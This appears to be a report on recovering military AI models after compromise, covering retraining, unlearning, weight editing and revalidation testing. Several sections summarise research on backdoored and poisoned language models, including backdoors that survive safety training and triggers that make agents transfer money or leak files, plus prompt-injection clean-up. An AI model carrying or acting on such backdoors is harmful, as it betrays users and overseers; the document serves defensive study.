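Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In March, some officials and contractors were already considering ways to remove Claude that would let them restore it quickly. Storing the old connections and workflows would make it easier to restore, provided someone keeps them up to date with the systems around them.

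## Retraining or repairing a compromised model

While crews fly with a fallback, the contractor must produce a model the unit can trust. The safest way is to discard the compromised weights and train new ones on checked data. Quicker repairs keep most of the old weights and change only the part that seems to cause the bad behaviour, so they are more likely to leave some of that behaviour in place. The table lists the repairs roughly from most to least thorough.

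| Repair | What the contractor needs | Computing | How a backdoor could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | All the training data, checked, and a clean pretrained model if it uses one | High | Poisoned examples remain, or the pretrained model has a backdoor |
| Retraining from an older version | A version older than the attack, and checked data from since then | Moderate | The attack began earlier than the contractor thinks |
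| Fine-tuning | Hundreds or thousands of clean examples | Low | Clean examples may not affect the weights that respond to the trigger |
| Machine unlearning | The bad examples, and often records of the training | Low to high | The contractor misses some bad examples or removes only part of their effect |
| Pruning or editing weights | The weights, some clean inputs and sometimes the trigger | Very low | The backdoor uses the same weights as ordinary behaviour |

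### Finding and dating the bad data

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the contractor leaves out the data that caused it. If analysts have images that show the fault, the contractor can run them through every stored version of the model to find where the fault first appears, which takes minutes. If the February version correctly labels armoured vehicles with an orange square on the roof, but the April version labels them as ambulances, the contractor can search the data log for images added between those two training runs.

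This gives the latest date on which the poisoning could have started, but it may have started earlier, because a backdoor may not work until there are enough poisoned examples. If the enemy added 60 poisoned images a month and the drone model needed about 250, as the language models described earlier did, the backdoor would first appear in the fifth month. The contractor would still have to find the poisoned images from the first four months.

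To narrow the search, the contractor can compare the model's internal activations on a mislabelled image with its activations on each training image, then look at the closest matches. If several came from the same labelling firm or upload, that batch is suspect. The contractor can check by training a copy without the batch and seeing whether the fault disappears. If there are eight suspect batches and one caused the fault on its own, the contractor could identify it in three training runs by leaving out half of the remaining suspects each time. At about nine hours per run, this would take a little over a day.

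If the fault disappears when the contractor retrains the model on all the logged data, that suggests someone tampered with the finished model file, and the data may be fine.

None of these tests works if nobody knows the trigger. The contractor then has to rely on access logs, the date of the break-in and the history of each data source. It can drop a suspect source that supplied 3% of the images. But if the source supplied all the summer footage, dropping it would leave the model with no training images of the vehicles that arrived in July, so it would be better to have new people relabel the footage.

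### Retraining from the start

The contractor sets the weights to new random values, or loads a pretrained model it trusts, and repeats the training on checked data. If the drone uses a small image model that trains on 100,000 images and passes through them 100 times, a processor that handles 300 images a second would finish in about nine hours. Checking the images would take much longer, about 278 hours at ten seconds each, or a working week for seven people.

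People checking labels shouldn't see the compromised model's labels. Contractors often use an existing model to suggest labels, and tired staff may accept its suggestions, which would copy the old mistakes into the new data. Language models can pass on hidden behaviour in a similar way when developers train a new model on an older one's answers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an attacker poisoned the "teacher" model's inputs and the "student" learned to leak data.

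A large language model is far harder to retrain from scratch. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each training token, or about 6.3 × 10^24 for a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. A thousand data-centre processors, each sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second, would need about six months. Few armed forces could do this in an emergency, and even those wouldn't have the vendor's training data, so they would have to replace the model or wait for the vendor to fix it.

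### Retraining from an older version

The contractor can save time by starting from a stored version that predates the attack. If that version learned from 80,000 of the drone model's images before the attack, people have to check only the 20,000 that came later, which takes about 56 hours. The contractor should mix some of the old images into the new training, because a model that trains only on new images can get worse at recognising what it learned earlier.

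As with rollback, the main danger is choosing a version that isn't old enough, and a partly poisoned version may show no fault in tests. Going back another three months requires some extra checking but gives a margin for error. The contractor can also give the unit a model built from the older version within days while retraining another from scratch.

### Fine-tuning and what survives it

Fine-tuning on clean images may barely change the weights that respond to the orange square, because training changes weights in response to errors and a backdoored model makes few errors on clean images. If the contractor knows the trigger, it can repair the model much more effectively by adding orange squares to vehicles in the training images and labeling those vehicles correctly.

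In 2024 researchers at Anthropic planted hidden behaviour in language models and then tried to remove it with the usual safety training. Some of it survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards for good answers) and adversarial training. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the triggers for the behaviour better without removing it.

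Later experiments have had mixed results. Souly and colleagues backdoored two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180, then fine-tuned both on clean examples. Between 50 and 100 clean examples were enough to make the backdoor much less effective, though it still sometimes worked. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted in an earlier training stage in models of three sizes.

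How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on the trigger the attacker chooses. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2 in which backdoors with short triggers nearly stopped working after one round of safety training, while those with long triggers still worked well after several. With a short trigger, the harmful request still dominates the model's internal activations, so safety training on similar requests overwrites the backdoor too. A long trigger changes the activations more, but it may also look odd enough for a person to notice.

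How well retraining works may also depend on the stage at which the model was attacked. Reese and colleagues report research in which poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data had effects that lasted through later safety training for three of four attack aims: making the model useless, changing its beliefs and stealing prompts. The effects of the fourth, making it answer forbidden requests, didn't last as well. When the aim was only to make the model useless, the effects could last with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned.

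These studies used different models, triggers and training, so they don't give one survival rate that a contractor could apply to its own model. They also tested language models, whereas the drone model is an image model. Fine-tuning is worth trying when the unit needs a better model within a day, but the unit should still treat the result as suspect, though less likely to be compromised.

### Overwriting an unknown backdoor

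Huang and colleagues tested a repair for defenders who don't know the original backdoor's trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a trigger of their own choice, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, as an agent for simulated office, banking and household tasks. The original triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, foreign languages and formal writing. These triggers made the agent take actions such as transferring money, changing a password or sending a file to an outsider.

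In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor erased the original. In the rest, the original trigger still had some effect, though it sometimes set off the second backdoor's action instead of its own. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't deliberately match its type, but could plant backdoors with several types of trigger in turn.

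Training the model to ignore the second trigger removed most of what was left. The researchers tried two ways of doing this:

- They trained the model to carry on with the user's task as though the trigger weren't there. The original backdoor then worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. The model completed about 4 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.
- They trained the model to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The original backdoor fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

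An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors. In models with two to four backdoors, adding a new one erased only about 36% of the originals. Training the model to ignore the new trigger still brought the original backdoors' success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

This is promising for a model that is too expensive to retrain, but 5% is a lenient threshold for success. If a trigger works 4% of the time and an agent meets it 100 times, the agent will probably transfer money or leak a file about four times. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the repaired model's middle layers, so later training might revive it. The defender also deliberately adds a backdoor to a working system, so someone has to check that the second step worked before anyone uses the model.

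### Unlearning known bad data

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular examples from a trained model. Researchers developed it largely for privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete their data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PDLRecover*, distinguish two kinds. If *M*(*x*) is the output of a model retrained without the bad data and *M′*(*x*) is the output of the repaired model, then:

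- exact unlearning requires *M′*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)
- approximate unlearning requires |*M′*(*x*) − *M*(*x*)| < ε, where ε is an error small enough to accept

Full retraining meets the exact standard, and a developer can reduce the computation it takes by preparing for it. In a design called SISA, the developer splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If all the poisoned images are in one part, only the model trained on that part needs retraining. But each model learns from a tenth of the data and may be less accurate. If the poison is spread across all ten parts, all ten models need retraining.

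Approximate methods change the existing weights instead. One estimates how much each bad example shifted the weights during training and subtracts that shift. Another continues training to make the model worse on the bad examples, and includes clean examples to limit the damage.

Approximate unlearning aims to produce a model that behaves almost the same as one retrained without the bad examples. A backdoor hardly affects ordinary images, so a contractor who compares the two models only on those may find a tiny difference even if the backdoor remains. The comparison has to include images with the trigger. Unlearning also depends on having found the bad examples. If the contractor finds only 300 of 600 poisoned images, the rest may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

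### Models trained at many sites

Units at several sites can train a shared model without sending their video to one place. Each site trains a copy on its own video and shares only its update, the proposed change to the weights. The sites then average their updates, giving more influence to sites with more data, and repeat the process. An enemy who controls one site can send harmful updates that make the shared model worse for everyone.

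Removing that site doesn't repair the model, because its harmful updates are already in the weights. The other sites calculated their later updates from the corrupted model, so those are also slightly wrong. The remaining sites could restart training from the beginning, but they would all have to be online for every round.

PDLRecover uses stored updates to avoid most of that work. For each old round, it estimates what an honest site's update would have been if the shared model hadn't been corrupted:

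estimated update = old update + *H* × (recovered weights − old weights)

*H* describes how quickly the update changes as the weights change. Suppose a model has only one weight. In the old round, that weight was 5 and a site's update was 4. If the weight in the recovered model is 4 and *H* is 2, the estimated update is 4 + 2 × (4 − 5) = 2. A real model has millions of weights, so the method approximates *H* from the differences between past rounds.

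The estimates drift, so the sites also calculate real updates in several rounds at the start, at regular intervals after that, and in several rounds at the end. If the original training took 200 rounds, the sites might calculate real updates in the first ten, every tenth round after that, and the last ten, for a total of 38 rounds.

Stored updates can reveal something about a site's images, which could matter if the images show where a unit operates. PDLRecover therefore splits each stored update into shares and gives them to different sites. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses an axis, and each share is one point on the line. A site can't infer anything about the height from its one point, but any two sites can calculate it by combining their points. The method can require more than two shares, and it still works if some sites drop out.

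Li and colleagues say that in simulations, their method produced a model comparable to a retrained one in much less time. However, the sites must have stored the updates before the attack and must know which site was malicious. If they remove an honest site by mistake and keep the malicious one, the method will rebuild the compromised model.

### Pruning and editing weights

To prune a model, a specialist runs clean images through it and removes the internal units that hardly ever respond, since a backdoor may depend on units that do little else. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of "fine-pruning", which adds a round of fine-tuning after the removal. Fine-pruning reduced the success of backdoor attacks without making the models less accurate on clean images. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor to use units that ordinary images also need, so that removing them would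 damage the model.

Newer methods edit the weights more precisely. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, describe one for language models, called NEEDLE, that needs no further training. The specialist has to know the trigger already. They run prompts with and without it, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction *b*, a list of numbers that describes how the trigger shifts the model's activations. The simplest edit changes each layer so that its output *h* no longer has any part that points along *b*:

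new output = *h* − (*b* · *h*) × *b*

Here *b* has length 1, and *b* · *h* measures how much of *h* points along *b*. Kim and colleagues found that this simple edit also made their model more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse them.

NEEDLE first finds four directions linked to refusal. It then calculates *u*, the part of *b* that is at right angles to all four, and makes its change only along *u*:

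new output = *h* − (*b* · *h*) × *u* ÷ |*u*|²

A two-number example shows the difference. Suppose *h* is (5, 5), *b* is (0.6, 0.8), and the first number controls refusal. Then *b* · *h* is 7. The simple edit gives (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor but also most of the refusal. For NEEDLE, *u* is (0, 0.8), which gives (5, −3.75). This also has no component along *b*, since 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the refusal number is still 5. But the second number changes more than under the simple edit, and this change grows as the backdoor and refusal directions overlap more.

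NEEDLE edits the weights that produce these outputs, one layer at a time from layer 12 to layer 34. After each layer, it corrects any drift that earlier edits caused in the refusal directions. Kim and colleagues report that, on average, the triggers succeeded less often after NEEDLE than after the other repairs they tested. The triggers never succeeded after NEEDLE in tests where the backdoor had made the model write malicious code. NEEDLE also changed the model's ordinary answers the least. The paper is still under peer review, and NEEDLE's developers ran the comparison.

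There is some evidence that this approach could also work on image models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found trigger directions in vision transformers, a common type of image model, and showed that changing the weights along them affected the backdoor. If the drone unit's specialists had confirmed the orange square as a trigger, they could try an edit within hours, but the contractor could also retrain the model overnight with correctly labelled squares, which is probably safer.

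### How fast the US Navy retrains its mine-hunting models

The US Navy's Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) gives some idea of how quickly a military can update a model. Underwater drones use its models to recognise mines in sonar and camera images. Domino, the project's main software supplier, reports in *Mean time to effect* (2026) that the Navy used to update the recognition software only during hardware maintenance, so a drone had to return to the surface and wait its turn. The project, which began in 2022, separated the software update schedule from the maintenance schedule.

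Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported the result of an exercise in autumn 2023. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, said they had cut the time needed to update a model by 97%, from six months to a few days. The supplier later gave different figures.

| Source of the figures | Task | Before | After |
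|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and Defense Innovation Unit | Model update | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |
| Domino, August 2026 | Loading onto the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab case study | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab case study | Loading onto the drones | 6 months | 2 weeks |

The case study, also from Domino Data Lab, gives two-week figures that may describe an earlier stage of the project or a more cautious count. If loading starts only after retraining ends, even Domino's faster figures add up to 12 days. Latent AI, another supplier, also advertises the 97% figure, but this is probably the same measurement as the official one because the two match so closely. All these numbers come from organisations that ran the project or sold software to it, so they are best read as claims about what is possible.

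The Navy awarded Domino $16.5 million in 2025 to continue the work, which by then was expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A contract worth up to $99.7 million followed in April 2026, during the conflict with Iran. In Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, described a hypothetical move of drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic to the Strait of Hormuz. He said they could be ready for Iranian mines in a week instead of a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

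*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes a four-month US operation in which underwater drones searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar and divers attached explosives to suspected mines. The article doesn't mention AMMO or say how the drones recognised mines, so it isn't evidence that the Navy retrained a model for the strait.

The AMMO team updated its models to handle new conditions, not to repair a known compromise. Navy Commander Eli Ford said the new models had been trained "against an expanded threat environment", according to Verdict. The team could assume its old data were sound and add to them. After an attack, the contractor would first have to trace the bad data and check the rest, which could take longer than the training.

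The Navy's figures may also be a poor guide for a drone unit on the Ukrainian front, which may see new camouflage every week and can often load an updated model onto a drone between flights, without waiting for a vessel to return from sea. The unit would have to time its own updates, from the first new image to the last updated drone, before relying on any figure in a plan.

### Letting the enemy poison the model again

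A unit that has just lost its model will want to retrain quickly on its latest footage, since that shows the vehicles it is fighting now. But the enemy controls much of what appears in that footage. An enemy that expects a hurried retraining could use the first attack to provoke it, then stage misleading scenes for the drones to film.

Suppose the contractor retrains on the 5,600 images that analysts checked over the past four weeks. If the enemy gets ten pictures a day of missile launchers under lorry-shaped covers into that set, and the analysts label them as lorries, 280 labels will be wrong, or 5% of the data. Adding an archive of 100,000 older images would reduce that share to less than 0.3%. This might not help much, though, if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as it did for backdoors in language models. The archive also contains no correctly labelled pictures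 of these covers to offset the wrong ones.

Attackers can also poison a language model through people's ratings of its answers. Reese and colleagues report a study of preference training in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data could produce harmful behaviour. Simple checks for unusual data failed to prevent it. If an intelligence cell collects its analysts' ratings to improve its model, an attacker with one stolen account might be able to submit enough bad ratings to affect the model.

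The contractor can reduce the risk by holding new footage for two or three weeks before using it. In that time, ground troops may reach some of the vehicles, or a thermal camera may show that a "lorry" has the wrong engine. The contractor can also limit how many images come from one road or one day, so that the enemy has to stage vehicles in many places. It can also train one model with the new footage and one without it, then have people check the images that the two models classify differently.

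A reasonable compromise is to first redeploy a model trained only on the checked archive. That model won't have been trained on the newest vehicles, so analysts can handle those by hand until someone has confirmed what they are.

### Cleaning up a language-model system

After a prompt injection, staff have to clean up everything around the language model instead of retraining it. This includes its document store, any notes it saved, its tools and the passwords that give it access to them.

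Researchers have paid much less attention to retraining or repairing compromised models than to prevention. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and sorts the 452 safeguards found in them by type.

| Type of safeguard | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Approved lists of tools, checks on where files came from | 247 | 54.6% |
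| Detective | Scanners, records of tool use | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Limited permissions, human approval | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Cleaning memory, removing poisoned documents | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, warning other users | 2 | 0.4% |

The figure of 2 in 452 is a little misleading, because this scheme classes deleting poisoned documents as corrective rather than recovery. A soldier would probably call both types recovery, which makes 16 safeguards, or 3.5%. The distinction between types is also uncertain, since the two people sorting the safeguards agreed on the type only 69% of the time before they settled their differences. But recovery safeguards are scarce under either count, and testing is limited too. The sources proposed 660 pairings of a safeguard with an attack. Researchers had tested 278 of these, and Truong-Le and colleagues judged the protection strong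 in only 32.

An intelligence cell whose agent has followed a hidden instruction could work in this order:

1. Disconnect the agent from its tools, and copy its logs, documents and memory as evidence.
2. Revoke the passwords, keys and access tokens that the agent could use. It may have sent them to the enemy, who can go on using them after the cell deletes the document.
3. Use the logs to find the document that carried the instruction, then look for others from the same source or with similar text.
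4. Delete those documents from the store, the search index and any copies that other systems keep.
5. Delete the notes that the agent saved after it first read the document, or restore its memory from before that date.
6. Check the tools and any other agents that received its output.
7. Issue new credentials with fewer permissions, and repeat the original task to see whether the bad behaviour returns.

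Revoking credentials early can break other programs that use the same ones. The cell can avoid this by giving each agent its own credentials from the start.

An agent's saved notes are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent reads a captured file in March and saves a note that a bridge is "not relevant to planning". If staff delete the file in April, the note remains, and it doesn't look like an instruction. It may have no effect until someone asks about the river. In the review, 31 of the 34 attacks on an agent's memory or document store took effect only when the agent retrieved the planted material. A week without problems after the clean-up is therefore weak evidence that it worked, and staff should ask the agent questions that would make it retrieve old notes.

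Tools can also change after the cell has approved them. An outside supplier might add an instruction to a tool's description, which the agent reads to decide when to use the tool. The cell should compare each description with the version it approved, and block automatic changes until it has finished.

If the cell has fine-tuned its model on the poisoned files, or on answers the agent gave after reading them, the attack may also have altered the model's weights. The contractor then has to discard that fine-tuning and fine-tune again from the last clean version.

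## Testing the new model before it returns to service

Suppose the contractor has retrained the drone unit's model on checked data, delivered it on a disk, and believes the orange-square backdoor is gone. The unit still has to revalidate the model by testing it before crews rely on it again. The table lists the quick tests first so that the unit can reject a bad model before spending a week on it. The times are rough estimates for a unit that already has a private test set.

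| Step | Time | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the original attack | Hours | The attack still works |
| Check ordinary performance | Hours | More errors than the last known-good version, especially on labels that affect strikes |
| Try variants of the attack | 1–3 days | A similar trigger works |
| Run the model beside the fallback without using its output | 3–15 days | Serious errors on current footage |
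| Return it to a few drones | About a week | Serious errors, or crews can't work with it |
| Return it to all drones | Days, as drones come back from patrols | The error rate rises |

### Repeating the attack

The testers photograph armoured vehicles with orange squares on their roofs, or paste squares into existing pictures, and run the images through the new model. They should also run them through the compromised model on an isolated computer. If the old model labels 280 of 300 vehicles as ambulances and the new one labels none that way, the repair has probably worked. If the old model also labels the vehicles correctly, the test is faulty, perhaps because the pasted squares are too small, and the new model's good result is not evidence that the repair worked.

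The choice of test depends on the attack. If the enemy hid missile launchers under lorry-shaped covers, for example, the testers need pictures of those covers. A model hardened against patterned panels will probably still fail on some of them, so the testers should compare its failure rate with the old model's rather than expect no failures.

### How many trials are enough

A clean result on 20 pictures is weak evidence, because a backdoor that works one time in ten would produce it about 12% of the time. If the model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, the testers set this chance to 5%:

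(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the new model completes 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 1%. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. Testers who use this method will set the limit below the true rate no more than about one time in 20. Even one failure considerably raises the number of trials needed to reach the same limit.

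| Failures seen | Upper limit | Trials for a 1% limit | Days at 200 a day | Trials for a 0.1% limit | Days at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 ÷ *n* | 300 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ *n* | 470 | 2.4 | 4,700 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ *n* | 630 | 3.2 | 6,300 | 32 |

The testers should set the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding pictures until the result looks good, the limit is no longer reliable.

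The times in the table apply when analysts have to work out what each image shows. If the testers staged the pictures, they already know the right labels and a computer can score 3,000 images in minutes, so the slow part is taking the pictures. If they photograph 25 vehicles from 12 angles each, the 300 pictures aren't independent. In the worst case they count as only 25 trials, which gives a limit of about 12%.

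A "failure" here has to mean a rare and serious error, such as labelling a tank as an ambulance. The drone model gets about 5% of ordinary images wrong, so testers should expect some errors in any set of 300 ordinary images.

### Why random trials say little about a chosen trigger

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to images like the ones in the test sample. Suppose the retrained model has a second, undiscovered backdoor triggered by a blue triangle. If a blue triangle appears by chance in one image in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including one. The model would almost certainly pass, and the testers could correctly report that it fails on less than 0.1% of ordinary images. The enemy could then paint blue triangles on 30 tanks, and the model might misidentify all 30.

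A larger random sample barely helps to find a backdoor, because the enemy decides when the trigger appears. The National Academies concluded that testing every possible trigger is intractable, so trust in the new model has to rest mainly on where its data and weights came from. Random trials are still good evidence about accidents, drift and retraining mistakes, which are more common than backdoors.

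### Ordinary performance

The testers next run the new model on the private test set and compare it with the last known-good version. Because the two models will share many errors, counting the images that only one of them gets wrong is better than comparing their error totals.

Suppose the old version gets 100 of 2,000 images wrong and the new one gets 110 wrong, with 70 errors in common. The old version alone is wrong on 30 images and the new one alone on 40. The difference is 10, and its standard error is the square root of 30 + 40, or about 8.4, so chance could easily explain it. If the new version alone were wrong on 60 images instead, the difference would be 30 and the standard error about 9.5. A difference of more than three standard errors is very unlikely to be chance, and the contractor should find out what went wrong.

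Testers should count errors separately for each important label. If the model correctly identifies all 20 ambulances in a test set, the upper limit on its failure rate for ambulances is about 14%. Testers would need about 300 ambulances, all identified correctly, to lower that limit to 1%.

The contractor shouldn't be able to keep submitting versions until one passes. If a bad model has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of five equally bad models passes is about 41%. The testers can reduce this risk by holding back part of the test set for the final version.

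Courtney, a US Navy officer, cites a Department of Defense manual, DoDM 5000.101, which requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. He adds that using independent data is harder when one armed service tests another's model, because the two may label and store their data differently. If Navy testers label an armoured ambulance "armoured vehicle" and Army testers label it "ambulance", someone has to relabel the pictures before the test can start.

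### Variants of the attack

A repair can stop the model responding to one trigger but not to a similar one. The testers should therefore change the colour, size, shape and position of the square, cover part of it with mud, and put it on other kinds of vehicle. If they tested ten variants with 60 independent pictures of each and the model made no errors, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 5% for each variant. Lowering every limit to 1% would take 3,000 pictures, again with no errors.

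It makes sense to start with 60 pictures of each variant and take more of any that causes even one error. Some variants will cause errors for ordinary reasons, such as a tarpaulin that hides most of the vehicle, so the testers should also take matching pictures without the square.

They should also give a copy of the new model to specialists who weren't involved in the repair and ask them to attack it however they like. Courtney recommends making such adversarial tests part of operational testing in general.

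### Running the model without using its output

Engineers call the next step shadow running. The new model processes the same video as the fallback, on board or after landing, but the crews don't see its labels and no other system receives them.

Running both models on each day's images tests the new one on current weather, cameras and vehicles, which the private set may not include. Suppose the models disagree on 600 of a day's 10,000 images, and the analysts can check 200. They could use 150 checks on the disagreements, where at least one model must be wrong, and the other 50 on random images to look for errors that both models make. They would find the new model's mistakes much faster this way than by checking 200 random images. But they should calculate its overall error rate from the random images alone, because the disagreements are unusually difficult.

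Three days of shadow running would reveal most gross faults, but testing against the 0.1% limit takes the full 15 days, with every check used on random images. An enemy who notices that the drones have changed models may avoid using a trigger during the test. Shadow running also can't show how crews will react to the labels.

### A few drones, then all of them

The unit can then use the new model on five of its 40 drones, with analysts confirming any label that could lead to a strike. The five should fly in different sectors, since a week of flights over a quiet road reveals little about how the model would perform during an assault. The commander should decide before the trial which errors will end it, because a bad label is easy to explain away once everyone wants the model back.

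A week of checks may not reveal a rare but serious error. If the model makes such an error on one image in 1,000, analysts who check 200 random images a day have about a 25% chance of seeing none in seven days.

If the trial goes well, technicians can load the model onto the other drones as they return. The unit should keep the fallback on board and reset its alarms to suit the new model's normal error rate.

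A unit under attack may not be able to wait three weeks. It can decide when to return the replacement by the same rule it used to withdraw the original, and use the new model if the chance that it is compromised is below the same threshold. During the assault, with only people as the fallback, that threshold was 50%, and the chance would probably be well below that for a model that had passed one day of tests. In the quiet sector, or with a good second model as the fallback, the threshold is much lower, so the unit would have more reason to finish the tests. If it returns the model early, it should continue the remaining tests while the model is in use.

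### Approval to operate

Passing the tests doesn't by itself allow a US unit to load the model. Software on Pentagon networks also needs an authorisation to operate (ATO). To grant one, a senior official called the authorising official reviews the evidence on the system's security and formally accepts the remaining risk. This decision is mainly about cybersecurity, so a system that labels tanks badly can still have a valid ATO.

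The main forms of approval under the Pentagon's long-standing risk management rules permit different things:

- A full ATO permits normal use, typically for up to three years or for as long as the system stays under continuous monitoring.
- An ATO with conditions permits operational use for a limited time while staff fix listed weaknesses or follow listed restrictions.
- An interim authorisation to test permits a system to run on a live network or with live data for a set period, but only for testing.

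The interim authorisation suits shadow running, because nobody acts on the model's output. Once five crews start to rely on the labels, the unit needs one of the other two authorisations. A conditional authorisation to operate could, for example, limit the model to reconnaissance or require analysts to confirm strike labels until the tests are complete. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to these rules that relies more on automation, so the names and steps may change.

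Courtney reports that approvals routinely take three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. In the Army, approval on an office network doesn't extend to equipment in the field, which needs its own assessment. The drone unit in its quiet sector loses one point a day by using its fallback, so it would lose 120 points during a four-month approval, as many as it would lose by using a compromised model for six days.

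Officials can do much of the work before an attack. They can approve the drone's computer, software and update process, so that only the weights are new. They can also agree on the test plan and the pass marks. Under a "continuous" ATO, a team can release updates without a new approval each time, provided it monitors its security constantly and protects its software supply chain. The unit should ask in advance whether new weights count as a routine update. After a break-in at the contractor, the official may suspend the continuous ATO because the supply chain may no longer be secure.

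The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also requires new tests after a system changes, including when machine learning causes the change. An authorization to operate (ATO) for an armed drone's computer wouldn't satisfy that requirement.

### The 30-day aim

Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 made the ability to deploy new models within 30 days of public release "a primary procurement criterion". This criterion would apply to a headquarters that replaces a compromised language model with a newly released commercial one. It does not apply to a repaired drone model, which is not released to the public, but it still affects how much testing time the Pentagon will consider normal.

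The memorandum argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law, and gave the Pentagon's chief AI office authority to speed up organisations' acceptance of each other's approvals. There is also a good security argument for speed, since a force that needs six months to approve any new model needs six months to approve a repaired one.

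Courtney points out that the 30-day aim assumes an approval process the services don't have, though he doesn't reject the aim itself. The board deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay. He would prefer a standing certification route with different levels of assurance, so that one service could normally accept a model another had tested. Each service now decides for itself what sample sizes and attack tests are sufficient. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force model that predicts engine faults, its testers wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's results.

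People who want more assurance can point to section 1513 of the 2026 defence act, which requires the Pentagon to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this section with the memorandum. They expect the Pentagon to favour speed, and they urge Congress to check that it weighs the two properly.

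The deadlines also favour speed. Under section 1533 of the same act, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard framework for assessing models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. The department could therefore field new models every month for more than a year before it has a common way to judge them. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a model that serves one drone unit might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

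Thirty days is a tight schedule even without paperwork. For example, checking 3,000 answers at 200 a day, followed by a week of limited use, would take 22 days. That may be enough for a chatbot that drafts emails on an already approved platform, because a person reads every draft and testers can accept a higher error rate. For a model that recommends targets, a fixed number of days is a poor standard, because the time needed depends on how rare failures have to be. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive some of the Pentagon's testing guidance, since much of it is the Pentagon's own policy, but it can't waive duties that Congress has imposed.

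### What Congress has proposed for fiscal 2027

Sections 1512 and 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May 2026, would affect these choices. They are separate from sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 act, although draft section 1512 refers to both of those because the new framework would have to fit with them.

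| Section | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 of the 2026 act | Law | A Pentagon-wide policy on AI security |
| 1513 of the 2026 act | Law | A security framework for AI contractors |
| 1512 of the 2027 draft | Proposed | Deploying AI systems within 30 days of public release |
| 1513 of the 2027 draft | Proposed | Policy on autonomous weapons and AI that influences the use of force |

Section 1512 of the House Armed Services Committee draft would make the 30-day aim a legal objective, but only for "enterprise" platforms, which are centrally managed and serve many parts of the department. It excludes platforms built for a single programme or mission, so it would probably cover GenAI.mil but not the drone unit's model. The framework would include attack tests, supplier checks, reuse of earlier approval documents, and a register of each system's versions and security status, and it would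 have to comply with existing testing rules. The draft doesn't specify what should happen if a model can't finish the required tests in 30 days. The chief AI office would measure how long evaluation, approval and updates take and report to Congress every year from fiscal 2027 to 2030.

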